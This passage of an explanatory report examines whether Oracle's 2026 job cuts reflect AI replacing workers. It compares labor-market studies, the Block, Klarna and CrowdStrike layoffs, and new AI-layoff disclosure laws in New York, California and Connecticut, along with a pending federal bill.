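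*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found a different result in Denmark. The study surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including software development and customer support, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots saved about 3% of their time on average, but their earnings and hours hardly changed. The study ruled out average effects larger than a percent or two.

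Both findings can be right. An average across all ages could miss a decline among the youngest, and Danish employers may have been slower to react. Both studies' data also ended by the summer of 2025, before companies had much experience with coding agents that work alone for hours.

More recent figures don't show AI replacing workers on a large scale either. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market data firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director in October 2026 that "we are not seeing that in the labor data". US unemployment was 4.1% that month, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Ryan Nunn of the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, told CFO Brew that hiring in finance and insurance had weakened a little as those industries adopted AI, but it had weakened in the wider economy too.

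This evidence doesn't show what happened at Oracle, because even 21,000 job cuts are too few to move national statistics. The payroll study is still relevant because it found harm among people at the start of their careers. Oracle's employees have been there for about eight years on average, and many of those who described their dismissals were senior. Replacing experienced staff with AI on that scale would have been unusual, at least by the standards of 2025.

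### Block, Klarna and CrowdStrike

Block, the American payments company behind Square and Cash App, made a much bolder claim than Oracle. In February 2026 its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced that it would cut its workforce by about 40%, from more than 10,000 employees to just under 6,000. Dorsey told shareholders that the business was strong and that a much smaller team using AI tools could do more and do it better. Block's shares rose more than 20% in after-hours trading.

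Dorsey soon conceded that Block had also hired too many people during the pandemic. It had fewer than 4,000 employees at the end of 2019, so even after the cut it was about 50% larger than it had been then. AI may be why Dorsey thought Block could manage with 6,000 people, but a company that had tripled its staff in a few years could have cut many jobs without it. Investors liked the explanation, as the rise in the share price shows, and that gives other chief executives a reason to copy it.

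The Swedish payments company Klarna is the best-known example of a reversal. In February 2024 it reported that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said Klarna had focused too much on cost and that service quality had suffered. The company began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

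But Klarna kept using automation. By November 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents. Its headcount had fallen from about 5,500 in 2022 to about 2,900, mostly because it didn't replace people who left. So the original claim was partly right about how much work AI could handle, but too optimistic about how customers would like it. The problem took over a year to become public, so one summer without damage doesn't prove that Oracle can do without the people it dismissed.

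CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, is the closest match to Oracle. In May 2025 it notified the SEC that it would cut about 500 jobs, 5% of its workforce, and attached a letter from its chief executive, George Kurtz. Kurtz wrote that "AI flattens our hiring curve" and makes the front and back office more efficient. Like Oracle, CrowdStrike sells AI products, described AI's benefits across the whole business and didn't say how many of the jobs AI had made unnecessary. It also planned to keep hiring engineers and staff who deal with customers.

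The phrase about hiring doesn't explain the layoffs very well. If AI lets a company grow without adding as many people, the company can advertise fewer jobs, but it doesn't have to dismiss 500 employees. Oracle's sentence about "reductions to our workforce" is vague enough to cover both reduced hiring and layoffs.

These cases don't support The Next Web's description of Oracle's filing as "the most candid admission yet" that AI is replacing jobs at scale. A year earlier, CrowdStrike had linked AI to layoffs in a document for the SEC that also gave the number of jobs. Block gave AI as the main reason for cutting two-fifths of its staff. Oracle named AI after a list of other reasons and didn't say how many of the cuts it accounted for. Oracle's statement is still more reliable than a chief executive's letter, because executives must certify the 10-K.

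### New York's question and the employers' answers

New York was the first state to ask employers about AI when they report mass layoffs. Since March 2025, its WARN notice form has included a checkbox for employers to indicate whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, and those who tick it must name the technology. The National Law Review reported that after a little more than a year, more than 160 companies had filed notices and none had blamed AI or automation.

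Over roughly the same period, companies told investors and the press that AI was behind tens of thousands of job cuts nationwide. Not all of those companies had staff in New York, and some of their plans were years from completion. But zero out of more than 160 is unlikely to reflect what was happening. It suggests that at least some employers leave AI off official forms, where mentioning it could bring unwelcome attention, while citing it in announcements to shareholders.

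The question is also badly designed. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that without clear guidance on what counts and whether employers must answer, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox." An employer that used AI to speed up a team and then cut two people from it could sincerely disagree with its own lawyers about whether automation contributed to the cuts.

Oracle filed a New York notice in April 2026 for 62 jobs in Westchester. New York's rules can apply to layoffs of as few as 25 people at one site, according to SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs*, so they cover some cuts that the federal law doesn't. Even if Oracle had truthfully ticked the box for AI on that notice, the disclosure would have covered only 62 people and wouldn't have shown how many of them AI had replaced.

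### Stricter rules in California and elsewhere

California will require much more information under a law its governor signed on 30 September 2026, which adds to the notices employers must already file for mass layoffs. Giella reports that the law takes effect in July 2027. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), applies the new duties when AI or other automation that replaces jobs causes a layoff "in whole or in substantial part". The employer must give the number, occupations and locations of the jobs concerned, the tasks the technology will take over and the type of system. The state will publish quarterly summaries.

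Lawmakers weakened the bill before passing it. An earlier version would have required 90 days' notice, given displaced workers first claim on other jobs at the company, and made employers report when they permanently stopped hiring for a job because of AI. The final version keeps the existing 60 days, and its only hiring provision orders the state's employment department to write a report by January 2028. The law also leaves the size thresholds and penalties unchanged, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026). Without employer reports on hiring, the law has a large gap, because the payroll study suggests that AI affects young people's hiring more than it pushes out existing staff.

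Since October 2026, Connecticut has required employers to say in their layoff notices whether the cuts are connected to AI or other technological change. New York's legislature passed a broader bill in June, the AI Labor Information Act, which would require any publicly traded company doing business in the state to estimate how many employees AI had displaced (Thompson Coburn, *New York Legislature Passes AI Workforce Impact Disclosure Bill*). In late August, its sponsors were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026). The law firm Seyfarth (2026) warned that the outcome of bills passed in June might not be known until the end of December. Giella didn't include the New York bill among the state laws in force on 3 December.

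Congress has not passed anything similar. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in 2025, and members of both parties introduced a House version in June 2026. Under the bill, companies and federal agencies would report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor, which would publish the results. The bill was still pending in early December 2026 and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless both chambers pass it.

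### What such reports would have revealed about Oracle

California's law would have been the most useful of these if it had taken effect two years earlier, in July 2025, just before the layoffs began. Oracle's notices there covered 1,245 jobs, many of them in software development, the one area where the company has clearly claimed that AI let it use fewer people. Oracle would have had to either list the developers AI had replaced and the tasks AI was taking over, or file ordinary notices, implying that AI was not a substantial cause. Readers could then have compared its answer with what it told investors in March.

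The law covers jobs that AI replaces or automates, so Oracle wouldn't have had to report a salesperson it dismissed to save money for data centres. It does seem to cover cuts made in expectation of AI, because employers must describe tasks that "will be automated", not only those that already are.

But most of the 21,000 would still not have been covered. Of the net fall in headcount, 12,000 was outside the United States, and California's notices cover only large layoffs at sites in that state. The federal bill would have covered AI-related layoffs throughout the country. New York's estimate of displaced employees would come closest to the number Oracle left out of its 10-K, though a company could calculate it in many ways.

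All these rules rely on the employer's account, and none requires proof that the work still gets done. If a product team shrank because coding agents had made everyone faster, Oracle could defend reporting all the lost jobs as AI layoffs, or none of them.
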